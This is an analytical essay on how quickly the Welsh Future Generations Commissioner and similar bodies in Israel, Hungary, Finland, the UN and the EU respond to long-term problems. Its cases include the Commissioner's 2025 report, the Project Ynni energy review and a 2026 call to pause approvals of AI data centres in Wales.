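Walker launched the 2025 report, which made 50 recommendations, on 29 April. Jane Hutt (2025), then the minister responsible for the Act, published an initial reply on 17 July, 79 days later. She welcomed the report and described what the government was already doing, but said ministers would consider the individual recommendations in the autumn. Walker had asked every public body to reply by the end of October, six months after the launch.

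On 9 February 2026 he told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2026) that all but four or five had replied. He thought the government's reply could have been stronger, and said the minister had agreed to look again at parts of it. *Cymru Can* reported 50 replies in July 2026, from 89% of the bodies covered, so about one in ten had apparently still not answered.

*Annex 1* (2026), the Welsh Government's reply to the 46 recommendations that concerned it, dates from March 2026, eleven months after Walker launched the report and about two months before the election. The government marked at least eleven of the recommendations for future consideration. It left several decisions to the next government, including whether to pass a law on culture and whether to give the environmental regulator new powers to fine polluters. Walker therefore planned to ask the new government for an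 updated reply by 1 November 2026, 18 months after the launch.

Much of this delay follows from the timing the Act requires. A report published a year before an election comes in time to influence manifestos, but it goes to ministers who have little time left and are reluctant to commit their successors. A report published just after an election would reach ministers with four years ahead of them, but they would already have made their promises to voters. It isn't obvious which timing is better, though the present one ensures that a new government has a fairly recent report when it sets its objectives.

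The first recommendation was a formal review of the Act. In July 2025 Hutt said she would consider an early evaluation of the Act in the autumn, and the findings of a Senedd inquiry once it finished. In March 2026 the government's position on the review was "considering positively for the future". *The people of Wales must help shape the next chapter*, from the Commissioner's office, reports that the Senedd committee backed a review the same month. Plaid Cymru promised one in its manifesto. Hardly anyone seems to have opposed the idea, but in July 2026, nearly 15 months after the recommendation, the Commissioner was still looking forward to working on the review with the new government.

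Some recommendations produced results sooner. Walker wanted all public bodies to become accredited as payers of the real living wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum. Of the 56 bodies, 13 were accredited when he published the report, and another four were by February 2026. About 90% had agreed, at least in principle, to have a plan for accreditation by 2027. Only half of the public services boards had assessed the risks of climate change to their areas before the report. By July 2026, all 13 had done so or were working on it, ahead of the end-of-2027 deadline.

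*Cymru Can* states that 22% of the recommendations had been "adopted" and 30% "accepted". The first figure is a poor measure of speed, because the Welsh Government also used "adopted" for things it was already doing. For example, it used the label for a recommendation to become a "Marmot nation", which means tackling health inequalities along lines set out by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot. Ministers had announced that policy on 26 March 2025, a month before the report came out. They also counted as adopted a recommendation to involve the public more, citing a 2021 law, and one for a skills plan, citing a 2023 plan. Earlier advice from Walker's office may have helped bring about some of these policies, but the report cannot have caused them.

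The 2025 report is also the only real test of the process in its first ten years. Howe published her report in May 2020, when the pandemic was taking up nearly all of the government's attention. Walker told the committee that 2025 was the first time anyone had followed the Act's process as intended.

### Formal reviews

The Act allows a review every year, but Howe carried out only two in seven years. One dealt with how public bodies buy goods and services. The other, completed in 2022, examined how the Welsh Government was applying the Act. The government responded in February 2023 with a plan of about 50 actions. Fifteen months later, in May 2024, it had completed 18 of them and made another 15 part of its ordinary procedures, together about two-thirds of the plan, while 17 were still in progress. Many of the actions were internal, such as new guidance for officials, and were presumably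 easier to carry out than a change in the law.

Walker's first review has taken a long time to start. In February 2026, almost three years into his term, he told the committee that he had a favoured subject but would not announce it until after the election, probably in May or June. He wanted to see the new government's programme first, because it might already include what he planned to recommend, or might change things so much that he would have to start again.

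The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announced the review on 15 July (Business News Wales, *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet*, 2026), ten weeks after the election. The review, called Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), examines how ministers and public bodies can move to renewable energy faster while giving communities more of the benefit. According to the announcement, reprinted in Marine Energy Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announces review into energy policy and decision-making*, the Commissioner would hear from public bodies, businesses and community groups in July and August, with a decision on the review's exact focus to follow in October. The announcement gave no date for a final report. By mid-November the Commissioner's office had posted news of the launch, in *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau'r Dyfodol yn lansio adolygiad mawr i gyflymu datblygiad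 ynni adnewyddadwy*.

About eight months separated Walker's evidence in February from the date he set for deciding exactly what to review. He had good reasons for each step, because energy is a huge subject and a badly chosen question could have wasted a year of his office's time. But the power to conduct a review, the strongest in the Act, is also one of the slowest to use, and the election delayed this review even though the Act does not link reviews to elections.

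### Israel, Hungary, Finland and the United Nations

Israel's Commission for Future Generations reviewed bills as they arrived rather than on a reporting cycle, so it could object before they became law. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, ran it for the Knesset, Israel's parliament. He could demand information from government bodies and give his opinion on any bill that might matter to future generations, including bills on technology and the environment. Parliamentary committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, so in practice he could delay a bill.

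Members of the Knesset complained that the commission cost too much and interfered with their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they did not replace him, and in 2010 they repealed the law.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had still stronger powers. He could investigate complaints, call on a polluter to stop, ask the authorities to suspend a decision, and take part in court cases. In January 2012, a new constitution merged Hungary's specialist ombudsmen, including his office, into a single office. A deputy there still speaks for future generations, but the general ombudsman makes the important decisions.

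Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted much longer. It was temporary at first and became permanent in 2000. Once in each four-year parliamentary term, the government presents a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee seldom deals with bills, though it can advise other committees on them. It chooses its own subjects to study, so it can take up a new technology without waiting for the next government report. Its 17 members can use what they learn in the rest of their parliamentary work.

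Parliaments may tend to get rid of future-generations bodies that can obstruct them and keep those that only give advice. The Israeli case supports this fairly directly. Hungary is weaker evidence, because its new constitution also took away the independence of the ombudsmen for data protection and minority rights. There are too few cases to rule out other explanations. For instance, the Finnish committee may have survived because its members are politicians themselves and have no reason to see it as a rival.

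International bodies are even slower. In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a legally non-binding Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028, at least four years after they adopted the declaration. The Progress Playbook's *Lessons from Wales future generations law* (2025) also mentions plans for a special envoy, who could speak up between meetings.

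The European Union appointed its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, in December 2024. The European Commission planned to produce its first strategy on the subject in early 2026, more than a year after he took office. Such a strategy mainly sets out what the Commission intends to propose, so any new law would take considerably longer.

| Body | Main powers | Regular cycle | Fastest instrument | Fate |
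|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wales: Commissioner, since 2016 | Advise, review public bodies, make recommendations | Main report every four or five years | Advice or a public statement | Active |
| Israel: commission, 2001–2006 | Demand information, give opinions on bills | None fixed; followed the Knesset's bills | Opinion before a bill passed | No successor; law repealed in 2010 |
| Hungary: ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Investigate complaints, seek suspension of decisions, take part in court cases | Annual report | Request to stop a harmful activity | Part of the general ombudsman's office since 2012 |
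| Finland: parliamentary committee, since 1993 | Answer the government's report on the future, study technology | Four years | Advice to another committee | Permanent since 2000 |
| UN: Declaration, 2024 | None that bind states | First review in the session opening in September 2028 | Statements by a planned envoy | First review still to come |
| EU: commissioner, since 2024 | Propose policy within the European Commission | Five-year term | Comments on draft policy | First strategy planned for 2026 |

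### Why the cycles are long

Elections determine most of the Welsh timetable, including when ministers set objectives and publish their predictions and when the Commissioner reports. As Project Ynni shows, they also affect work that the Act lets him do at any time, because an adviser who wants results has to wait until somebody in office can act on the advice.

The official measures of progress also change slowly. The Welsh government reports every year on 50 national indicators. One is healthy life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live in good health. British statisticians usually combine three years of data to estimate it, because single-year figures are too erratic. A new health policy could work well for several years before this indicator reflected it. Reporting on such indicators every six months would add hardly any information.

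Consultation also takes time. Before publishing a Future Generations Report, the Commissioner must consult all 55 public bodies the Act now covers. He must also consult trade unions and representatives of voluntary organisations, businesses, and residents of every part of Wales. This requirement is reasonable because he is unelected and future generations cannot correct him. Public bodies are probably also more willing to follow advice they helped to shape.

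Money is another limit. When eight more public bodies came under the Act in 2024, the Commissioner received no extra funding to support them. He told the Senedd committee that his budget usually rises by a standard 2%, regardless of what he says he needs, and that he still finds out his budget only one year at a time. His office has raised a further £2.9 million over nine years, largely by charging for places on a leadership course for young people, but it has to spend that money on additional activities. The office therefore has to concentrate on a few subjects and set other work aside to take on an urgent new one.

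Finally, the Commissioner can advise but not issue orders, so he has to persuade people, and keep persuading them when ministers change. Walker said he had seen too many reports whose recommendations people forgot. He intends to check progress on his own 50 recommendations every year for the rest of his term. This may well be a good use of his time, but it leaves less time for new work.

More money would shorten some of these delays, and ministers could change the reporting period by regulation, without a new Act, but neither step would make healthy life expectancy respond faster.

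### Quicker, less formal channels

Most of the Commissioner's work takes place outside the formal cycle. Walker told the committee that his office had provided 825 pieces of advice and support in the first nine months of 2025–26, up from 540 in the whole of the previous year. His summary of the year, *A year of impact, powering change*, records 492 occasions of expert advice, presumably using a narrower definition. Neither number shows how often anyone took the advice.

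Advice can have the most effect before a government has published anything. Officials drafting an environmental governance bill consulted the Commissioner's office early, and Walker says there are many other examples. He meets the First Minister once or twice a year and raises some objections privately. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because a minister who changes a draft after a private conversation has no reason to announce it.

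His staff also sit on working groups. They helped an independent advisory group on Wales's future electricity grid, which published its recommendations on 21 January 2026. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Letter to Rebecca Evans MS* (2026) followed about two weeks later and advised a minister on local ownership of energy projects and payments to nearby communities. That is much faster than 18 months. But at the February hearing, a member of the Senedd committee complained that the grid group's report had "said absolutely nothing" about involving communities or anything else of use, so a seat on a group doesn't guarantee much influence.

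Public statements are faster still. In *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, Price (2026) reports that in October 2026 Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" ahead of a Welsh Government announcement about the M4 motorway. Walker has also made a public statement about AI, as the headline *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* shows.

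The M4 relief road is also the best-known case in which a Commissioner publicly objected and then got the decision she wanted. Howe argued in 2017 against building the road around Newport, and in June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and environmental impact. She cannot take all the credit, since many environmental groups had also opposed the road and it would have cost well over a billion pounds. She objected quickly, but the decision still took about two years. It came in time because construction had not started.

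## What have future-generations bodies done about AI?

The Welsh Commissioner's office named AI as a theme in 2023 and advised on it privately for most of the next three years. In November 2026 it asked for a pause on approving new AI data centres. Finland's Committee for the Future took up AI earlier but mainly studied it.

### The Welsh record

| Date | What the Commissioner's office did | AI at about that time |
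|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | First Future Generations Report, with a chapter on skills and automation | OpenAI described GPT-3, which few people outside the field noticed |
| November 2023 | Strategy naming AI as a theme to explore | A year after ChatGPT; Bletchley Park summit on AI safety |
| April 2025 | Second report, with a heading for food but none for AI | METR had just found the time horizon doubling every seven months |
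| February 2026 | Evidence to the Senedd about its AI work | METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for a new model by March |
| July 2026 | Annual report with a section on AI | Worries about AI and cybersecurity were changing attitudes to regulation |
| November 2026 | Call to pause approvals of AI data centres | METR put the longest horizon at about a working week |

Sophie Howe's 2020 report treated AI mainly as something that would change people's jobs, but her office seems to have thought about it more widely. KHub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), a page on a document-sharing website for public servants, lists two of the office's blog posts entitled "Should robots speak Welsh?", which probably date from Howe's time. The question suits a future-generations body because a small language could lose ground if people spend their days talking to machines that work better in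 English. The Welsh Government's *AI Plan for Wales*, written in 2025, promises to give AI developers better access to Welsh-language data. Ministers already wanted a million Welsh speakers by 2050, so they may well have thought of this without the blog posts.

Derek Walker became Future Generations Commissioner for Wales in March 2023, and his office involved more than 1,400 people in deciding what it should work on until 2030. The resulting strategy, Cymru Can ("Wales can", also the name of the 2026 briefing), set out five missions, none of them about AI. Walker listed AI and the food system among the subjects that connect the missions and that his team would "explore in more detail".

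The passage that KHub quotes from the strategy is mostly about Wales missing out. Almost one in five people there lacked basic digital skills, and some areas were short of data and infrastructure. (It isn't clear whether "infrastructure" included data centres, which Walker would want to pause three years later.)

The office named AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, which was fairly quick for a public body, but this didn't commit it to any particular action. Food soon got more attention than AI. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) has a chapter called "A Focus on Food" and none on AI. *Future Generations Report 2025*, a summary of Walker's main report by the voluntary-sector group GVS, lists the subjects of his 50 recommendations as climate and nature, health and well-being, culture and the Welsh language, food, and a well-being economy. AI may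 not get its own heading until the next report, in 2029.

*Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service, describes a May 2025 report by the Senedd's economy committee on "AI growth zones", where the UK Government speeds up planning and grid connections for data centres. The committee recommended that the Welsh Government set out how it would support any zones in Wales and help deal with their higher energy and water use. Its members faced elections and had no special duty to people not yet born, but they raised this long-term effect of AI in a formal report 18 months before Walker called for a pause.

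### Advising from the inside

Walker and two of his directors gave evidence to a Senedd committee in February 2026, and AI came up because a member asked about it. Heledd Morgan, who leads the office's work on AI, said the subject had been "a bit of a challenge". The office had limited capacity, public bodies were keener to work on food, and other organisations were already doing quite a lot. Her team had therefore concentrated on bringing together people who might not otherwise have met. It also sat on a public-sector leadership group and tried to shape guidance that the Welsh Government's new Office for AI was preparing. Walker had helped with an online course that explains AI to public servants in terms of the Act.

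The Welsh Government's Office for AI is the clearest result Morgan could point to. Her team had recommended that the government set up a dedicated resource for AI, and it did. She didn't say when they recommended it, and the idea wasn't new, since the UK Government had created its own Office for AI in 2018. Wales247 reports that the First Minister announced the Welsh office along with £2.5 million to help public services make the best use of AI. The recommendation may have helped, but a government that keen on AI might have set up the office anyway.

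The decision to put food first is easy to defend, because a small office should probably work where it can make the most difference. By July 2026, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales could report that 15 councils had been persuaded to develop local food resilience plans and that ministers had committed to a national food strategy, but he had nothing comparable to report on AI.

Morgan's point that others were already working on AI is less convincing, because much of that work aimed to get Wales to use more of it. The government's AI plan lists a "Data Centre Boom" among its immediate opportunities to attract investment. The plan also cites the Act, requires decisions about adopting AI to consider future generations, and promises a better understanding of AI's environmental impact. But in January 2026 a Senedd member asked how the government was preparing for the water that AI data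 centres would use, and the answer was rather thin. According to the Senedd's *WQ98006* (2026), the minister replied within a week that an advisory group would help and that officials were discussing cooling with the operators. An independent office with a duty to the long term could have pressed the government for more.

The office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales still covered AI unevenly in its publications that summer. In *Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*, Walker urged the new Senedd to prevent future crises in food, energy, nature and public health. The office's July briefing on the Act mentions AI once, in brackets, though other briefings in the series dealt with other ministers' responsibilities. But the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), published the same month, has a section called "AI & the Future" under the heading "critical focus".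 The section is three pages long, compared with five for food. Walker's summary of the year describes progress on food but doesn't mention AI.

### The call to pause data centres

Walker made a much stronger demand in an announcement on 20 November. He called for a pause on approving new AI data centres in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place, and for decisions about them to follow the Act (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata*, 2026).

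Woodgate explains that Welsh planning policy, unlike policy in England and Scotland, doesn't mention data centres, so councils don't have to give any specific weight to the need for them. A council can judge whether a site is too noisy or too close to houses, but it is badly placed to judge how many data centres the whole country can supply with electricity and water.

Wales was also about to get many more data centres. Those it had in 2024 had a capacity of 154 megawatts, the highest in Great Britain outside London. Woodgate lists developments of 150 megawatts in Cardiff, 200 in Newport and 349 on Anglesey, which together are more than four times that capacity. Another campus, in Bridgend, would be about four times the size of an existing 148-megawatt campus, adding nearly 600 megawatts.

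A pause on new approvals would come too late for some of these. Microsoft was already building the Newport centre, and the Bridgend campus had permission. Together, the two account for roughly 800 megawatts, about five times the 2024 total. Cardiff Council had approved a separate data centre at Rover Way in March 2026. In the first section's terms, Walker acted after the problem was clear (*K*), but only the sites without approval had not yet reached entrenchment (*E*).

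He still chose a sensible target, because the Welsh Government controls planning but has little say over how companies train or release AI models. Ministers could introduce a pause, but Walker can only ask for one. According to the website of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, he cannot intervene in planning decisions. He could use a formal review to examine how public bodies make such decisions, but not to overturn them. Project Ynni, his current review of energy policy, might eventually cover data centres' electricity demand.

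### Who had already raised it?

By the time Walker spoke, data centres were a familiar political issue. Thompson (2026), in *‘Slam the brakes’ on new data centres or risk water shortages*, reported in August that Zack Polanski, the Green Party leader, wanted tighter planning rules. In a petition that was online by 27 October, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* (2026), Friends of the Earth asked for a moratorium until Wales had a clear plan explaining why it needed data centres and how many it could support while meeting its climate and nature targets. Walker made a very similar demand at least three weeks later.

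A late call from a public official can still help, because ministers may find an independent Commissioner harder to dismiss than a petition. He soon had at least one new ally. On 4 December Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reported that CPRW, the Welsh countryside charity, backed a pause pending a full assessment of the centres' collective environmental impact. That collective impact is probably the best argument for a pause, since a council that considers one application at a time might approve ten centres that each seem acceptable but together use too much water.

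Opponents of a pause had mostly stated their position before Walker made his call. *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* (James, 2026) reported on 9 September that Andy Burnham understood the concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment. *Healey keen for more UK data centres* (Corbett, 2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, was ready to back more of them for storing sensitive information, but wanted to avoid the "free-for-all" that had caused a backlash in the United States. The previous Welsh Government had argued that data centres would bring Wales grid connections it might otherwise wait many years for. Adam Price, the minister now responsible for enterprise and energy, has said that Wales should benefit from the centres and not merely host them, which leaves room for conditions but doesn't sound like support for a pause.

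Some environmental arguments also favour building in Wales, where cool weather reduces the need for cooling water. Woodgate compares a Google data centre in Dublin that consumes 400,000 litres a year with one in Idaho that consumes 3.4 billion, though the two may differ in other ways. If a Welsh pause sent a project to a hotter or drier place, Wales would save water, but the other place would have to supply it. Local supplies still matter, though, and water companies have said that the system near the Bridgend site has limited capacity to serve it.

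The Welsh Government seems not to have replied publicly by 5 December, only 15 days after the announcement. Even if ministers agree to a pause, its length would depend on how fast they wrote the guidance. They took eleven months to reply fully to Walker's 2025 report.

### The Cardiff decision

One data centre got a last-minute reprieve in November, but the order of events makes it hard to attribute the reprieve to Walker's announcement. A developer wanted to build the data centre on a park-and-ride site in east Cardiff, with a capacity of about 150 megawatts, almost as much as all Welsh data centres had in 2024. Residents objected, partly because the site had a bus service to the University Hospital of Wales until the operator withdrew it in 2023. The Senedd rejected a petition against the plan because the plan was "a matter for the local authority".

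Ministers then issued a holding direction, Molloy (2026) reported on 4 September in *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*. A holding direction stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take over the decision. The site's MP, Jo Stevens, backed the project, and Shipton (2026), in *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre*, described her as apparently the first elected politician to do so.

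*Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) reported on 12 November that ministers had taken over the decision on the data centre less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Opponents had feared that councillors would follow their officers' recommendation.

This was eight days before Walker's announcement. He might have advised ministers privately, as he sometimes does, but there is no public evidence that he did, and local opposition is enough to explain the call-in. Ministers could still approve the application, and unless they write guidance first, they will decide it without a national policy on data centres.

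Scotland's Children and Young People's Commissioner is a useful comparison, although she speaks for living children and not for future generations. In *Children's Commissioner warns Scottish Government over proposed data centre guidance* (2026), published in mid-November, she said that the guidance must take account of children's views and of assessments of their rights. She could try to change the guidance because the Scottish Government had already proposed it, whereas Walker was still asking for guidance to be created.

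### Other countries and the United Nations

Israel's commission and Hungary's independent ombudsman had little chance to do anything about the present boom in AI. Both no longer existed by early 2012, several months before a neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off the boom.

The United Nations has acted on AI through the Global Digital Compact rather than its Declaration on Future Generations. Governments adopted both in September 2024, but put their commitments on AI in the compact. The declaration deals with technology in general terms and sets up no body to work on AI. In August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the General Assembly followed up on the compact by creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but it set no binding rules.

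The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers in the British Parliament, began work in 2017. It discussed catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, well before most politicians took an interest. It had no powers and a tiny staff. Its organisers took some credit for a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, which reported in December 2021, but the inquiry covered risk planning in general and did not focus on AI.

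Finland's Committee for the Future probably has the best claim to have addressed AI early. In 2013 it published a study of a hundred technologies that might transform society, including self-driving cars and automatic translation. An updated version in 2018 gave neural networks a prominent place. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government devoted its regular report on the future to changes in work, including those caused by automation. The committee drafted parliament's reply, so it was using a formal channel to address automation about five years before ChatGPT was released.

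The committee also questioned GPT-3 at a hearing in 2021. This was partly a stunt, and nobody should have relied on the model's answers about poverty or unemployment. But it let politicians see what a language model could do, more than a year before the public could try ChatGPT.

Changes resulting from the committee's work are much harder to find. Finland started a national AI programme in 2017, but the economics ministry ran it, and its main aim was to help Finnish businesses and public services use AI. The committee may have made members of parliament better informed when they later considered AI legislation, but Finland's main rules on AI come from the European Union's AI Act.

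## Can future-generations bodies act early enough on AI?

Derek Walker, the Welsh Commissioner, called for a pause on new data centres when Microsoft was already building one in Newport. One late intervention might only reflect an office's priorities. A more serious worry is that future-generations bodies will always be late on AI, whoever runs them. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. Some choices about AI stay cheap to change only briefly.
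2. The formal instruments of future-generations bodies, such as reports and reviews, take longer than that.
3. These bodies have no faster channel with comparable effect.
4. They protect future people only by acting within that time.

So, for those choices, they act too late.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to choices that soon become hard to change. Someone could accept it and still think future-generations bodies are useful for the rest of AI policy.

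### How many choices close quickly?

Some choices about AI quickly become irreversible, since a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. But much of AI policy concerns slower decisions. A council that buys an AI system on a five-year contract has to decide again when the contract ends, so guidance published in the fourth year can still inform the renewal. Legal principles last longer still. A right to have a person check an automated decision applies to next year's systems as well as this year's. The political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy notes in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* that when a constitution states general principles instead of specific rules, later generations can reinterpret them as circumstances change. For choices like these, a five-year cycle seems adequate.

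People often decide quickly on things that last a long time. Microsoft's agreement to buy nuclear electricity runs for 20 years, but it was easiest to influence before anyone signed it. The long life of a power station or data centre is a reason for future-generations bodies to get involved early, and doesn't mean they have plenty of time.

A slow body that misses the first decisions of a kind can still influence later ones. Suppose its advice arrives five years after a country starts approving data centres. If the approvals are spread evenly over 20 years, the advice is in time for three quarters of them. If most come early, with the yearly number halving every three years, it is in time for less than a third. A five-year cycle is therefore much better suited to contracts and legal principles, which come up repeatedly, than to a building boom.

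### Are the formal instruments too slow?

The delays in Wales have been long, but the Act mostly sets deadlines. The Commissioner must publish his main report at least a year before an election, and could publish it much earlier. Public bodies also have a standing duty to take the long term into account, which applies when a council buys an AI system, whether or not the Commissioner has written anything about AI.

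Bodies in other countries have had formal powers that worked faster. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) reports that Hungary's ombudsman took on more than 200 substantive cases a year and succeeded in many of them. Israel's commission could delay a bill while parliament was still considering it. So a body can represent future people without working in cycles of several years.

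However, neither body kept its powers for long. Jones and colleagues describe a dilemma between proposals that would protect future generations but are politically unrealistic and proposals that are realistic but too weak. They recommend that a British body start without substantive powers. (Their table of institutions lists the Welsh Commissioner's recommendations as binding, which would make Wales an example of a strong body that survived. In fact, public bodies can decline his recommendations if they give reasons.)

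The standing duty to consider the long term has survived, but it is easy to overlook when nobody says what it means in a particular case. It had applied to Welsh ministers for about ten years when Walker had to ask them for national guidance on data centres. The premise is therefore too strong about what formal instruments can do, though it describes today's instruments fairly well.

### Can they act faster informally?

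A commissioner can comment quickly on political events. On 19 May 2026, less than two weeks after the Welsh election, Walker (2026), in *A Warning from the Future*, welcomed the new government's commitments on food, energy and nature that reflected his recommendations. He also asked the Senedd to set up its own Committee for the Future, but he didn't mention AI.

A newspaper article and the Commissioner's main report are both only advice, and only a formal review obliges ministers to respond. Early private advice on a draft bill may well achieve more than any of these. The slow and fast channels therefore differ less in effect than the argument implies.

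Still, a quick statement is usually useful only if it draws on earlier work. Walker's office had spent years on food and had a toolkit for councils and a network of experts, so it could comment usefully on a new food policy within a day. It had done much less on AI. An office that hasn't studied a subject can speak about it just as fast, but ministers have less reason to listen.

Who makes the choice also matters. Welsh ministers, who decide about planning, have at least some reason to answer an independent Commissioner. A company about to release a model has hardly any. For choices that companies make on their own, the premise seems true.

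### Can they do the work beforehand?

A future-generations body can protect people by preparing others to act, long before anyone knows exactly what will go wrong. Similarly, a fire inspector who makes a builder install sprinklers doesn't have to be there when the fire starts. This is the strongest objection to the argument that these bodies are too slow to keep pace with AI, because it allows the body itself to be slow.

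One way to act early is to make whoever proposes a bill assess its long-term effects before parliament votes, so that the assessment doesn't have to wait for a review cycle. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose requiring legislators to publish a "posterity impact statement" with any bill that has significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They cite a British bill that would have required public bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead. Jones and colleagues similarly want the explanatory notes to every government bill to describe its long-term risks.

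Another way is to train people. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, a unit in the prime minister's office, runs workshops that teach civil servants to plan for several possible futures and to look for "weak signals" of large changes. Walker's office launched something similar in 2025, a network for public servants called Hwb Dyfodol ("Future Hub"). His colleague Heledd Morgan told the Senedd committee that the network's membership had grown by 300%, and that nearly all of the eight bodies that had recently come under the Act had benefited from joining. The office was also training people to train others, because it could not keep up with requests for advice.

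Preparation can help even with harms that nobody has predicted. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, a 2021 article in Policy Quarterly, recommends timely action against the harms people expect and resilience against those they don't. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers will cope better with a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system carries it out. Ahern (2025) adds that a government may do better to respond to foresight first by directing resources and building expertise, rather than by making new rules straight away. In the earlier worked example, these measures raise *q*, the chance that somebody acts in time, whether or not that person has any contact with the Commissioner.

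The main difficulty is that some of this preparation still relies on prediction. A 25-year impact statement about AI would be the sort of forecast that Collingridge distrusted, and Ajeya Cotra thought her one-year forecast of AI's abilities was far off within about two months. An official who has to write such a statement might well fill it with guesses. General training and resilience avoid this problem, but there is little evidence of how much they achieve. The growth of Hwb Dyfodol shows that public servants want the training, but not that it has changed any of their decisions.

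This reply weakens the objection but does not make the premise true. The premise is that acting within the short time is the *only* way to protect future people, which is false if preparation works at all. But a body that relies on preparation must prepare before the choice arises, and none of the bodies in the last section had done much to prepare for AI.

### Three cases

Even when a body is late, its advice may be worth having. A late correction can prevent harm that hasn't happened yet and repair some of the harm that has. Let *F* be the share of the total harm that has already happened when the correction takes effect, and *R* the share of that harm that people can repair. The share of the total that a late correction can still prevent or repair is

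1 − *F*(1 − *R*).

Under the Welsh timetable, up to five and a half years can pass between the discovery of a problem and ministers setting new objectives.

Some fast harms can be reversed. For example, a council might use an AI system to clear a backlog of benefit claims, and the system might wrongly reject thousands of them in one month. All the harm happens long before the correction, so *F* is 1. But the council can reopen the claims and pay what it owes. If this repairs 90% of the harm, the late correction is still worth 90% as much as a perfectly timed one. The other 10% might include harm to families who lost their homes while they waited, which is a good reason for courts and ordinary regulators to act sooner.

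**A slow harm that cannot be reversed.** Children in Welsh-speaking families spend more and more time talking to machines that work better in English. Each year for 50 years, 2% of the families who would have passed the language on stop doing so, and none go back. After five and a half years, *F* is 0.11 and *R* is 0, so a correction can still prevent 89% of the loss.

Here the risk is that nobody notices the problem. In *Anticipatory Governance* (2016), the New Zealand policy scholar Jonathan Boston calls such problems "creeping" and explains why governments neglect them. The authorities may not detect them early, more urgent business distracts ministers, responsibility is split between departments, and the costs of acting come long before the benefits. A body that reports every few years and doesn't face elections is fairly well suited to this kind of problem. However, the 11% figure assumes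 a steady loss. If a language declines much faster once a village has too few speakers, the loss from waiting five years could be far greater.

**Some harms are fast and cannot be reversed.** For example, a developer might publish the weights of a model that can help people design a dangerous virus, and strangers might copy them within hours. If the harm is losing the chance to keep this ability out of circulation, *F* is 1 and *R* is 0, so a late correction has no value.

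Since *F* and *R* both lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives zero only when *F* is 1 and *R* is 0. Later correction can therefore do nothing only when a harm is both irreversible and fast relative to the body's time to act. A quicker body would face fewer such cases, but no body could be quick enough for all of them.

Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed one world war and the United Nations another. He allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, but notes that climate change is a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, while AI is a fast challenge without one. Governments can't rely on learning from a crisis if the first one does permanent damage, because the institutions created in response could prevent only later crises.

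A future-generations body can help with a harm of this kind only before it happens. Neither the Welsh Commissioner nor Welsh ministers have a say over the release of AI models. But the Commissioner could press the UK Government to require evidence that a very capable model is safe before its developer publishes it, and he could encourage Welsh hospitals to prepare for an outbreak. He would have to do both while the danger was still hypothetical, when ministers are hardest to persuade.

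### Writers on future people and speed

Writers on representing future people have said little about harms that develop quickly. The 24 chapters of *Institutions for Future Generations* (González-Ricoy and Gosseries, 2016) cover topics such as a world climate bank, youth quotas in parliament and pension funds, but no chapter title mentions AI, emerging technology or the speed of change.

Boston warns that governments may be slow to adjust their rules to drones and driverless vehicles, and may fail to consider the effects of advanced robotics and AI. He also argues for reviewing risks regularly, noting that income inequality ranked as the most likely risk in the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks in 2013 and 2014 but was not in the top five in 2015. But his eight examples of creeping problems, which include obesity, traffic congestion and biodiversity loss, all develop slowly, and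 none is a new technology. An earlier lecture, *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014), lists eleven tasks for long-term government and puts assessing new technology last, though the list may be in no particular order.

Jones and colleagues name AI as a possible source of catastrophe and recommend that any new future-generations body have an explicit duty to consider such risks. They say that only Israel's commission had technology in its mandate, although they also report that Finland's committee must cover technology's effects on society. They say little about speed, apart from noting that British royal commissions take two to four years on average to report, and they reject a royal commission mainly because it would be temporary.

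González-Ricoy doesn't discuss AI, but he compares how well different institutions adapt. Independent bodies can respond to new information more easily than fixed rules can, which makes them a good choice where the future is very uncertain. But he also points out that a parliament may keep such a body accountable by giving it a narrow mandate and monitoring it closely, which takes away some of its flexibility. For rules, he suggests tying them in advance to something politicians can't easily manipulate, such as new findings in climate science, so that they change without a new political decision.

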